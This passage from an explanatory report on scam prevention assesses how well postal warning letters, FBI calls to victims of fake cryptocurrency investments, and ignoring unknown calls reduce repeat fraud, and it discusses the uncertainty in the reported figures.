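| Repeated mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

The small difference between households sent one letter and those sent none could easily be due to chance. The effect of repeated mailings was statistically significant, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from less than one percentage point to nearly ten. The share who paid again was 18 percent lower among households sent repeated mailings than among those sent no warning. Langton and DeLiema put the reduction in risk at 22 percent in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, perhaps because they calculated it differently. At either figure, most of the households that would have paid again without a warning still did.

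The mailings also seem to have done little to protect the people who paid most often. About three-quarters of the households were already listed in databases seized from the fraudsters. Among these households, 17.7 percent of those sent no warning paid exactly once during the four months, compared with 11.7 percent of those sent repeated mailings. In both groups, 13.9 percent paid twice or more. The numbers are too small to be sure of this pattern, but frequent payers account for most of the money lost to mail fraud, so the mailings may have reduced losses by less than they reduced the number of victims.

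The third group was still receiving mailings for part of the four months, and the last went out in early May, less than three months before monitoring ended. The trial therefore can't show whether the effect would have faded as it did in the experiment by Burke and colleagues. It may also understate the mailings' effect on people who read them, because many people didn't recall the letter. The share who did was about 60 percent according to the final report's text, but only about a third according to its table.

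### Interrupting a fraud in progress

In Operation Level Up, FBI agents contact people who appear to be paying into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The warning is about the fraud the victims are in, so they don't have to remember a general lesson for months. Of the 3,780 people the agents notified in 2025, 78 percent didn't know they were being defrauded.

According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the FBI estimates that this saved them $225.9 million, or about $60,000 per person. Agents intervened before one victim could withdraw $750,000 in retirement savings, and before another could sell a house and pay a scammer $500,000. They also referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

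Such cases show that the calls almost certainly help some people, but the total amount they save is uncertain. The FBI had no comparison group, so it had to estimate what people would have paid if nobody had called. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious on their own, and the 22 percent who already knew about the fraud may have stopped paying before the call. The published figures also don't show how many of the people the FBI notified later paid another scammer.

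Agents also have to persuade people that they are really from the FBI, because scammers impersonate the bureau. One did so with Anne after her romance with the fake Brad Pitt ended. A victim who has learned to distrust such calls may hang up on a real agent.

### Whether refusing reduces later contact

Official advice often suggests that people can avoid scams by not responding. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* recommends letting unknown calls go to voicemail, and the FTC review suggests that blocking calls or hanging up on telemarketers may reduce exposure. Neither cites a measurement of whether people who do this get fewer scam calls afterward. Blocking stops some calls from getting through, but scammers may keep dialing.

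Ignoring scammers might plausibly help. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* notes that scammers use unsolicited messages to find people who respond, then target them more directly. The romance-baiting workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed dropped people who seldom replied. Someone who never answers is therefore less likely to get a second message from the same scammer. But silence has no effect on a gang that dials numbers in sequence or bought the number from somebody else.

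Refusing probably helps less after a person has paid, because the scammer already knows they can pay. The Scam Empire agents kept pursuing some victims who refused to invest more.

Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022) report in *A MOMENT'S NOTICE* that people who had lost money to a scam in the past year had 58 percent more encounters with fraud than people who hadn't. Scammers may have contacted them more often because they had paid before, or meeting more scams may have made them more likely to lose money. The survey asked people only once, so it can't show which came first. Researchers could test whether answering calls leads to more scam calls by setting up new phone numbers, answering calls to a randomly chosen half, and counting the scam calls each half later receives.

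A warning can make people less likely to pay without reducing how often scammers contact them. The postal inspectors told recipients in their letter that their names might be on a list that scammers trade and sell, but the mailings could not take them off it. Suppose a woman gets 20 fraudulent letters a year and sends money in response to 10 percent of them, until a warning lowers this to 8 percent. Her average would fall from two payments a year to 1.6. If her name is sold again and she starts getting 25 letters a year, she is back to two payments, and anyone who counted only her payments would conclude that the warning hadn't worked.
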